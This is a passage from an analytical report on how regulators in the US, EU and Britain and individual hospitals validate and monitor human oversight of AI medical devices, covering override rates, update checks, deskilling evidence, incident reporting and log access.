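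|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device processes data from past patients | Nothing directly, since nobody is supervising |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs during real care, with its output hidden from staff | How many errors staff would need to catch |
| Standardised patient interactions | Trained actors play patients | Whether the device escalates in time, but not how real patients respond |
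| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases | Whether experts recognise errors when looking for them is their task |
| Prospective study | People use the device in actual care | Whether operators catch errors during normal work, if enough errors occur |

Only the last approach includes an operator doing their normal job, so a company could get excellent results from the first four and still not know whether a tired nurse would notice a wrong answer. If its safety case depends on the nurse noticing, it also needs a human factors study with hidden errors.

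The people who judge the output should be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. According to Innolitics, FDA would expect the same independence if the judge were a language model. Automated judges would make large tests affordable. But two language models can make the same mistake, so the manufacturer should have clinicians check a sample of the verdicts, including some verdicts that no error was present.

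Human review is a poor safeguard for some functions, however good the study is. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that FDA singles out measurement, signal processing and laboratory diagnostic functions, because users may have no independent way to tell whether the output is correct. A file shouldn't list "clinician reviews the result" as a risk control for a number the clinician can't check.

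### Accepting more uncertainty before release

FDA also asks whether it should accept greater uncertainty about a generative AI device before release if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Arnold & Porter lists the monitoring under consideration as repeating the benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review samples of real output, and watching for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly supports the idea. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the software in one group of patients, whereas monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. It also says the cost of premarket evidence can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. Innolitics sells regulatory services to these companies and has campaigned for the change since 2024, but its point about unpredicted failures is sound.

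The argument against this is that patients face unknown risks in the meantime. Suppose a device has 10,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in 50 of them (0.5%). Clinicians who review 200 conversations at random have only a 63% chance of seeing at least one of the 50. They would have to review about 600 to raise the chance to 95%. The errors continue until someone identifies the cause and the manufacturer fixes it.

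Monitoring after release would be a reasonable substitute for premarket evidence when errors are mild, reversible and easy to detect, but it's a poor one when a single error can kill. If human oversight is one of the safeguards, the manufacturer should also have to show before release that operators can stop the device, because any plan to monitor and correct the device depends on that.

Lenz doubts that FDA would readily make the exchange. The agency has suggested in earlier guidance that later data could fill gaps in premarket evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept this. She also thinks the postmarket proposals may require new legal powers.

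Under the TEMPO pilot programme, companies can collect real-world data while exempt from premarket authorisation requirements, according to MedTech Dive. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone through an AI voice agent. With a device like that, the patient may be the only person present when something goes wrong, so the quality of monitoring matters more than usual.

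Many of these products depend on a language model that another company can update, so the manufacturer may not control every change that monitoring has to detect. FDA suggests that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the agency for device manufacturers to cite. These filings could include commitments to give notice of updates. Until such filings exist, a manufacturer should require notice of model changes by contract and record the exact model version with each test result.

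### What the comments say

The FDA received more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*), and their advice differs widely. They came from patients, healthcare providers and medical technology companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation (AMA).

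Healthcare providers and businesses disagree most clearly about the value of human reviewers. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents businesses, wants FDA to consider whether a human reviews the output, and how qualified that reviewer is, when it rates the consequences of an error. In the Chamber's view, a tool for patients shouldn't automatically count as higher risk if someone qualified checks the output before anyone acts on it.

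Both positions are reasonable, but they conflict if a manufacturer uses the reviewer to justify a lower risk rating and then blames the same reviewer for a missed error. A fair rule would let the manufacturer claim credit only for the catch rate it has measured and keep it responsible for the errors that get through.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, using objective criteria developed with industry and standards bodies. This seems right for oversight, because an operator needs to know which tasks the device does badly, and a single competency score wouldn't show that. The Chamber also asks FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would provide enough evidence, though it could never be enough on its own for a device that relies on its operator to catch errors.

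Companies may be less willing to accept monitoring in exchange for reduced premarket evidence once they see the monitoring requirements. In response to an earlier FDA request for comments, AdvaMed opposed "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements" for monitoring AI devices and preferred to rely on existing quality systems and international standards, MedTech Dive reported. If FDA required less premarket evidence and industry kept monitoring flexible, patients could have less assurance both before and after devices reach the market.

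### Staged authorisation in Britain

Britain's device regulations date from 2002 and contain no equivalent of Article 14. Approved bodies, the British counterparts of notified bodies, assess devices above the lowest risk class, while manufacturers certify ordinary Class I devices themselves. A manufacturer can present oversight as a risk control in its British file, but no separate rule requires it to validate that control.

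If the government adopts the National Commission's September 2026 recommendation of staged authorisation, the contents of that file may have to change. A device would probably get restricted permission first, and the manufacturer would then have to justify broader permission. The file would need to define the restrictions, the evidence for lifting them, and the results that would return the device to the previous stage.

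Staged authorisation also accepts some uncertainty before release, but it can limit how many patients are exposed to it. Suppose the first stage covers 500 patients and none suffers serious harm. The true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 of the next 10,000 patients. A regulator might therefore allow 3,000 patients in the second stage instead of opening the device to everyone. The approach in FDA's discussion paper could be combined with limits like these, and US and UK officials have been comparing approaches. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that, at a conference in Boston in October, they discussed frameworks better suited to generative AI.

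### What public summaries disclose

Hospitals and researchers rarely see the full file. For most American devices, they have only the summary that FDA publishes after authorisation. Several research teams have counted what these summaries contain.

Eric Wu and colleagues examined 130 AI devices in a 2021 article in *Nature Medicine*. The manufacturers had reported only retrospective studies for 126 of them, and most of the studies didn't compare clinicians working with and without the AI. That comparison is the minimum needed to judge whether a clinician and the device work well together.

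Daniel Windecker and colleagues covered 903 devices in a larger 2025 audit in *JAMA Network Open*. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24%), and did neither for the remaining 180. In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation for 226 of 521 devices (43%).

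These audits counted clinical studies, so they don't show how many manufacturers carried out human factors tests. The two need separate counts because a company can report one without the other, as UpDoc did when its summary included usability tests but no clinical ones.

A company's 510(k) summary has to discuss clinical data if the decision relied on them, so when a summary mentions no clinical study, FDA probably cleared the device without relying on one. Readers can conclude much less from a missing human factors test. The company may have submitted a long report that its summary leaves out, and instead of a summary, some companies file a statement promising to provide information on request. FDA reviewers may also have decided that the device needed no such test because a use error couldn't cause serious harm.

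A favourable summary doesn't prove much. "Human factors validation completed successfully" could describe a test in which 15 nurses found the right buttons on a pump that never malfunctioned. A reader would need to know whether the test included a hidden fault and how many participants noticed it.

Europe publishes less about most AI devices. Manufacturers of Class III and implantable devices must produce a public summary of safety and clinical performance, but manufacturers of Class IIa imaging products don't have to, and the technical file is confidential for all of them. A European hospital that wants to know how often radiologists caught the software's errors will usually have to ask the manufacturer.

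### The three systems compared

| | European Union, from August 2028 | United States | Great Britain, at present |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the manufacturer must show | The device is safe and performs as intended, and people can effectively oversee it | The device is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one on the market; human factors results where use errors could cause serious harm | The device meets the general safety requirements; oversight counts only as a risk control |
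| Who checks | A notified body, which samples files in Classes IIa and IIb | FDA reviewers | An approved body, or the manufacturer itself for ordinary Class I devices |
| What is left to judgement | How much oversight is proportionate, and how to validate it | Which tests a particular device needs, and how far monitoring can replace them | Whether the manufacturer needs to test oversight at all |

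None of the three regulatory systems sets a minimum share of faults that operators must catch. The manufacturer has to propose a figure and defend it, preferably before it runs the study. In the United States, it can ask FDA in a pre-submission meeting whether 54 nurses out of 60 would be enough. A notified body may discuss its procedures with an applicant but can't act as a consultant, so a European manufacturer is more likely to find out whether its figure is acceptable after the study is finished.

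## Running oversight in the hospital and checking that it still works

A manufacturer tests oversight with nurses, patients and equipment it has chosen. After the sale, the hospital decides who watches the device, what else that person has to do, and how staff manage when the device fails. Oversight that passed the manufacturer's tests can stop working when a ward loses two nurses or the device gets a software update.

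### What Article 26 requires

Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the duties of deployers. For medical devices it takes effect on 2 August 2028, the same day as Article 14, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. Under the official text, online as the European Commission's *Article 26*, a hospital must:

- take technical and organisational measures to ensure that staff use the device according to its instructions;
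- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need;
- ensure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the device and report risks and serious incidents;
- keep the device's automatic logs for at least six months, where it controls them.

The hospital may organise its staff as it sees fit, but it still has to carry out the oversight measures in the instructions. If the instructions limit each nurse to supervising four pumps, a hospital that gives a nurse six is in breach, however well trained the nurse is.

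If the hospital has reason to think a device may be dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and promptly inform the manufacturer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Patients on a closed-loop noradrenaline pump still need the drug, so the hospital can suspend the pump safely only if it has enough ordinary pumps and people who can run them.

### The hospital's duty and the clinician's

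The deployer duties in Article 26 are better read as binding the hospital than the professionals it employs. The Act's definition of a deployer, quoted by the German electrical engineering association VDE, includes individuals as well as organisations, and the Royal College of Radiologists' *Global approaches to AI in radiology* reads it as covering both healthcare organisations and the professionals they employ. A doctor who buys a device for their own practice is certainly a deployer. But an employed nurse uses a pump under the hospital's authority, and the duty to assign an overseer makes little sense if the overseer is also the deployer.

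Clinicians keep their ordinary professional duties, such as examining the patient, acting on what they see and reporting problems. Suppose a nurse supervising eight pumps misses a fault, having never practised responding to one. It may be reasonable to ask whether the nurse should have noticed, but the hospital was still responsible for staffing and training, even if its policy states that "the clinician remains responsible at all times".

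At a roundtable described in the National AI Commission's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Research Engagement Report*, companies that make healthcare AI raised a similar concern, that clinicians could become "liability sinks" who take the blame for errors that the AI and the wider system helped to cause. British law on this is unsettled. In *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists asks for a national deliberation on who should be liable, including in cases where not using an AI might count as malpractice.

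### Authority to stop the device

Authority is the easiest part of Article 26 for a hospital to neglect, because training certificates don't record it. A nurse who knows how to stop a pump but has to ask a doctor first doesn't have the authority to stop it.

Suppose a fault becomes dangerous after 15 minutes. The nurse notices it after 6 minutes and needs 1 minute to stop the pump, which leaves 8 to spare. If the nurse has to wait 10 minutes for a doctor to call back, the pump stops 2 minutes too late. (The figures are illustrative.)

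A hospital's written policy should therefore let anyone assigned to oversee a device end automatic control without asking permission. The nurse then calls a doctor, who decides on further treatment and whether to restart. The policy has to cover nights, weekends and agency staff. It also has to provide for a colleague to look after the nurse's other patients in the meantime, which is part of the "support" that Article 26 mentions.

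Written permission to override an AI may not be enough for staff to do it. In focus groups with 117 participants from 31 organisations, British health professionals told the National AI Commission that whether people can question or override an AI depends on their workplace culture, and that less experienced staff may be reluctant to do so. A hospital can test this with a drill in which a senior doctor insists that the pump is fine and a junior nurse has to decide whether to stop it. Managers should also avoid punishing needless stops made in good faith, because a nurse reprimanded for one will probably wait longer next time.

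Someone also needs the power to suspend a device throughout the hospital, and that person must be reachable at three in the morning.

### Before the device treats anyone

The Royal College of Radiologists sets out a procedure for British hospitals in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026). Each department names one person responsible for monitoring and keeps an inventory of its AI devices, including the software version in use. It also has the supplier confirm in writing which patients each device is meant for.

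The college illustrates the last point with a hypothetical case. An AI moves abnormal head scans to the top of the radiologist's list, but it isn't approved for children. A child with bleeding in the brain has a scan, and the radiographer notices the abnormality but says nothing, assuming the AI will flag it. The radiologist finds the bleeding several hours later. The department then keeps the AI for adults and moves every child's head scan to the top of the list.

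Next comes a local acceptance test, because a device may perform differently on the hospital's own scanners and patients. The usual method is shadow mode, with the AI's output hidden from clinicians. The college's example is software that detects pneumothorax, air around the lung that can make it collapse. The hospital calculates an "enhanced detection rate":

extra true cases found by the AI ÷ all confirmed cases

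If there were 60 confirmed cases and the AI flagged 3 that the original reports had missed, the rate is 5%. The real benefit will probably be smaller, because radiologists may dismiss some of the AI's correct flags.

The college's larger audit counts a case as a true negative when the AI and the radiologist's report agree that there is no pneumothorax, so it records a success even if both missed one. The college says the ideal comparison is with pathology results or the patient's final outcome. A hospital could at least check which patients came back within a few days.

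Shadow mode can't test a stop button or an alarm. For a closed-loop pump, staff should run the device on the ward without a patient, unplug the sensor, and check that the alarm reaches the right nurse's phone. They should also press the stop button while the pump is connected to the hospital's own network.

### Training and staffing

The college recommends that staff use offline practice or a simulator to learn to interpret AI output and override wrong results. Suppliers should tell staff where the device tends to fail. For example, some software misses lung nodules next to the mediastinum, the central part of the chest. A simulation can include such a nodule along with others that the software finds.

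For a pump, the exercise should continue after the pump stops, because the nurse then has to set a manual rate, check the patient and hand over to a colleague. The hospital should train new staff before their first shift with the device and repeat the training after a major update.

Oversight also takes staff time. In the college's 2024 census of radiology departments, 56% reported that AI had made no difference to their workload and 37% that AI had increased it. The college, the medical physicists' institute IPEM and the radiographers' society SCoR have jointly called for funded training and protected time, according to IPEM's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*. A hospital that buys an AI to save staff time and cuts posts before measuring any saving may lose the people it needs to oversee the AI.

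### Working without the device

In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how the Mayo Clinic in the United States monitors 17 imaging algorithms that it developed itself. One of them outlines arteries in the head and neck so that specialists can build a 3D model. The work took a median of 19 minutes with the AI's outline and 44 minutes when the software failed and the specialists had to start from nothing.

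That algorithm averages 159 runs a week, so a complete outage could add about 66 hours of work a week. This is a rough upper estimate, since some runs may go unused. A hospital's manual procedure therefore has to specify how to do the work by hand, who will do it, and which cases can wait. It should also specify who declares an outage and how staff will find out, so that nobody takes a silent device to mean that nothing is wrong. Staff should rehearse the procedure, preferably on a busy day.

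### Rules for updates

Two cases in the Royal College of Radiologists' guidance show why hospitals need rules for updates. In the first, a site upgraded the software on its mammography system without changing the AI that read the images. The share of women the AI flagged for recall tripled to nearly half, because the new images had different contrast. Recalibrating the AI brought its recall rate back to normal.

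In the second, the supplier updated a tool that measures lung nodules on CT scans. The hospital ran both versions on the same scans, and they disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. In about 20% of patients, the measured sizes differed enough to change the follow-up. The hospital can conclude from such a comparison that the earlier acceptance test no longer applies, but not which version was right.

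The hospital's contract for the device should require notice of every update, including changes to a language model that another company supplies. Before any patient depends on a new version, the hospital can run it on a saved set of past cases with known answers and compare the results. For a treatment device, engineers should also check that the update hasn't changed the clinician's limits and settings. Staff need to know what has changed, and the hospital needs a way to return to the old version. The hospital should repeat these checks when it introduces a new scanner, glucose meter or laboratory system.

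### What to log

A useful log lets someone reconstruct what the device did, what the operator did and what happened to the patient.

| Event | What to record with it | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Input data, software version, any case the device couldn't process | A fall may mean that data no longer reach the device |
| Override | The recommendation, the person's choice, a brief reason | Better or worse advice, or a change in how carefully people check it |
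| Stop | Time of the command, time control ended, who restarted it | More stops may point to a fault; none at all may mean that staff are afraid to stop it |
| Alarm | Cause, priority, whether it needed action | More needless alarms usually mean slower responses later |
| Time to response | When someone arrived and when they acted | Slower responses may mean too few staff |
| Outcome | The patient's condition after a set time | Helps show whether the device or the person was right |

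Even a simple count can reveal a serious failure. Staff at the Mayo Clinic get a weekly email with the number of algorithm runs, which is how they noticed that runs of two algorithms had fallen to zero. One maps nerve fibres in the brain, and technologists had changed the scan label it searched for. The other outlines the prostate before radiotherapy, and a change in the computer network had cut it off. The team also noticed an unexpected rise in radiologists' recorded responses to a third algorithm, and traced it to a new user who had been responding to the wrong results.

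Cook and colleagues warn that no single measure of use is accurate. An algorithm can run without anyone looking at the result, and a radiologist can use the result without clicking "accept". Mayo also has a dedicated team and wrote its own software, so a small hospital using purchased products may find this much harder.

The log should include cases the device didn't process, because leaving them out makes the device look more effective than it is. *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT* reports that the sensitivity of software that looks for blood clots in the lungs rose from 84.6% in one period to 90.9% in a later one. Those figures exclude scans the software hadn't analysed, which made up 13 of 59 scans in the first period and 6 of 46 in the second. If clots were as common in those scans as in the rest, the software found only about 66% of all clots in the first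 period and 79% in the second. With so few scans, the improvement could be due to chance.

### What an override rate means

Suppose clinicians override 40 of an AI's 1,000 recommendations in a month. This 4% override rate could come from three very different situations.

| | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones overridden | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good judgement | 45 | 36 | 9 | 4 |
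| Needless rejection | 10 | 4 | 6 | 36 |
| Failing model | 120 | 38 | 82 | 2 |

The failing model is the most dangerous case, but it would look the best if reviewers checked only the overrides, because clinicians were right in 38 of those 40. The 82 errors are among the recommendations clinicians accepted, so reviewers have to sample both overrides and accepted recommendations.

Older prescribing software shows how misleading the override rate can be. Nanji, Slight and colleagues (2014) found in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* that clinicians overrode 52.6% of 157,483 alerts, and that about half of the overrides were appropriate. Clinicians overrode allergy alerts and kidney function alerts at nearly the same rate (77% and 78%), but reviewers judged 92% of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12% of the kidney overrides. These alerts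 came from fixed rules, so the percentages may not apply to AI, but override rates for AI are also difficult to interpret.

Disagreement rates in mammography are similarly hard to interpret. In the Singapore reader study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, consultants disagreed with the AI in about 16% of readings and junior residents in about 19%. The rates are close, but the consultants were right noticeably more often when they disagreed.

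If an AI works without a clinician checking each case, there are no overrides to count. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI has classified as normal.

### A worked monthly review

This illustrative hospital uses software that recommends insulin doses. It makes 1,000 recommendations a month, and staff have been overriding an average of 40.

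The count will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 6.2. A common rule, used in control charts, is to investigate any count more than three standard deviations from the average. Here that means 59 or more overrides, or 21 or fewer. The lower limit matters because a sharp fall may mean that staff have stopped checking.

In an ordinary month, a pharmacist and a doctor review 20 overrides and 60 accepted recommendations. In October the number of overrides reaches 62, so they review all of them, along with 200 of the 938 accepted recommendations.

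1. They find that 48 overrides were right and 14 were needless.
2. They find that 6 of the 200 accepted recommendations were wrong. At that rate, about 28 of the 938 were wrong, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to 60.
3. They estimate that the software made 48 + 28 = 76 wrong recommendations, compared with about 45 in a normal month.
4. They look for a pattern and find that 31 of the 48 correct overrides came from one ward, which had switched to new glucose meters on 9 October.

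The ward returns to manual dosing the same day. The hospital informs the manufacturer, compares the new meters' readings with laboratory results, and checks every patient on the ward who received a software-recommended dose after 9 October. Other wards continue to use the software, but reviewers look at a sample of their cases each week. The ward starts using the software again only when the person responsible for monitoring has seen the meters pass the comparison.

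The threshold detects large changes well, but not small ones. If the true override rate rose from 4% to 5%, the count would reach 59 in only about one month in nine. Adding up the excess over several months would detect the change sooner.

Audits also need enough cases to distinguish a real change from chance. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of a disagreement rate that rises from 3% to 8% between two audits and prompts a targeted review. That rise could easily be chance if each audit covered 100 cases (3 disagreements, then 8), but almost certainly not if each covered 1,000.

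A stop command that fails, a dose above a built-in limit or a serious injury should trigger an investigation the same day, without waiting for a monthly review, even if it happens only once.

### Whether clinicians lose skill

A manual procedure works only if staff can still do the job without the AI. The best-known evidence that they may lose this ability is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy. As part of a trial, they used the AI on some days and not on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

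The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. That would be a loss of attention more than of skill, and it might be easier to reverse.

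The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, partway through the study. The centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists, and total examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Examinations with AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. This was also below the earlier 28.4%, although the difference wasn't statistically significant after adjustment. Loss of skill doesn't easily explain a lower rate in examinations with AI. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed the same.

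A newer Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed, and measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
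|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI than before it. But the result for experienced doctors is compatible with odds up to 24% lower, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate loss. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase. The doctors in Norway stopped using the AI completely, whereas the Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without it, which may have affected how hard they looked without it.

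In a review, Sánchez found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study and called it an early signal. That seems right. The risk is plausible enough for a hospital to check its own staff for deskilling, but too uncertain to justify withholding a useful AI.

Checking individual doctors this way would be difficult. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 examinations without AI in each period. Turning the AI off that often could also deprive patients of its benefit. The hospital could instead ask doctors to read a set of recorded examinations with known answers twice a year, which would be quicker and wouldn't put any patient at risk.

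### Reporting incidents

When a hospital identifies a serious incident, Article 26 requires it to inform the manufacturer immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Article 72 requires the manufacturer to actively collect and analyse data on how the device performs throughout its life. Under the device regulation, the manufacturer must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days, or within 10 days if a patient has died. To avoid double reporting, the AI Act requires a separate report on a medical device only when the incident involves a breach of fundamental rights.

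In Britain, the Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to report adverse incidents through both the hospital's incident system and the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, whether or not the supplier is involved. It defines an adverse incident as one that injured someone, almost did, or affected their diagnosis or treatment. A nurse who stops a faulty pump before it harms a patient should therefore still report it, so that other hospitals with the same pump learn of the fault.

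The report should include the software version, the alarm history, the operator's commands and the settings at the time. Staff should save the log before restarting or updating the device.

Incident reports alone will miss many problems. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that reporting rates for medical devices are typically low. Companies told the National AI Commission that the Yellow Card scheme is poorly suited to AI, and that regulators should require built-in logging instead of relying on clinicians' reports. Clinicians can report errors they notice, but a slow decline in performance across thousands of cases will usually be visible only in the logs.

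### Who pays for monitoring

Much hospital monitoring is still manual and reactive, according to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. If each case in the insulin example takes five minutes to review, the 80 cases in an ordinary month take nearly 7 hours. A hospital with 20 such devices would need about 130 hours a month, which is most of a full-time post.

Britain's National Commission recommended continuous monitoring and staged authorisation in September 2026. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the commission also proposed a "shared-responsibility model", in which contracts would divide duties between manufacturer and hospital so that frontline staff aren't solely responsible for monitoring.

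In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients in England, welcomed the shared responsibility and said it wants patients and staff to have easy ways to raise concerns. In *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* (2026), the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the support for monitoring. Neither organisation said who should pay. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the Commission, said in a statement published by the MHRA that the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI. Harvey's *Sharp focus* (2026) similarly argues that monitoring will benefit patients only if someone enforces and funds it.

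In January, the radiologists' college had proposed a partial answer, a single national system that would collect performance data and clinicians' concerns and quickly alert other hospitals. Hospitals would not each have to build their own system for every new device, and small manufacturers could use the national one too. The college acknowledges that it would take time to build. Local clinicians would also still have to judge whether an override was right.

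The manufacturer could reasonably pay for logging, dashboards and tests of each update, since it can spread those costs over all its customers. The hospital would pay for reviewing cases and training staff, and should count those hours as part of the cost of buying the device. If an AI saves a department 100 hours a month but takes 30 to monitor, the net saving is 70 hours.

### Who sees the logs

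The hospital's duty to keep logs covers only the logs it controls. If the device runs on the manufacturer's servers, the manufacturer may hold the only complete copy. The radiologists worry about suppliers "marking their own homework", and the only remedy is to let someone else see the raw data. The contract should give the hospital a full copy of the logs in a format it can analyse, including after the contract ends.

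Logs also record how staff behave. The companies at the Commission's roundtable suggested tracking how heavily clinicians rely on AI, which would help detect automation bias. But if managers can see that one nurse stopped a pump four times in a month, that nurse may hesitate to stop it again. The hospital could show the review team names only when the team needs to ask about a case, and give managers only ward totals. Under Article 26, an employer must also tell affected workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk AI system on them at work.

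The manufacturer needs enough detail to find faults, but it rarely needs patients' or nurses' names. Regulators and incident investigators should be able to get the full record. The Commission recommends giving the public searchable safety information on each device, including adverse incidents. This information would need to show how widely hospitals use each device and how thoroughly they report incidents. Otherwise, devices used in the hospitals that monitor most carefully could look the most dangerous.
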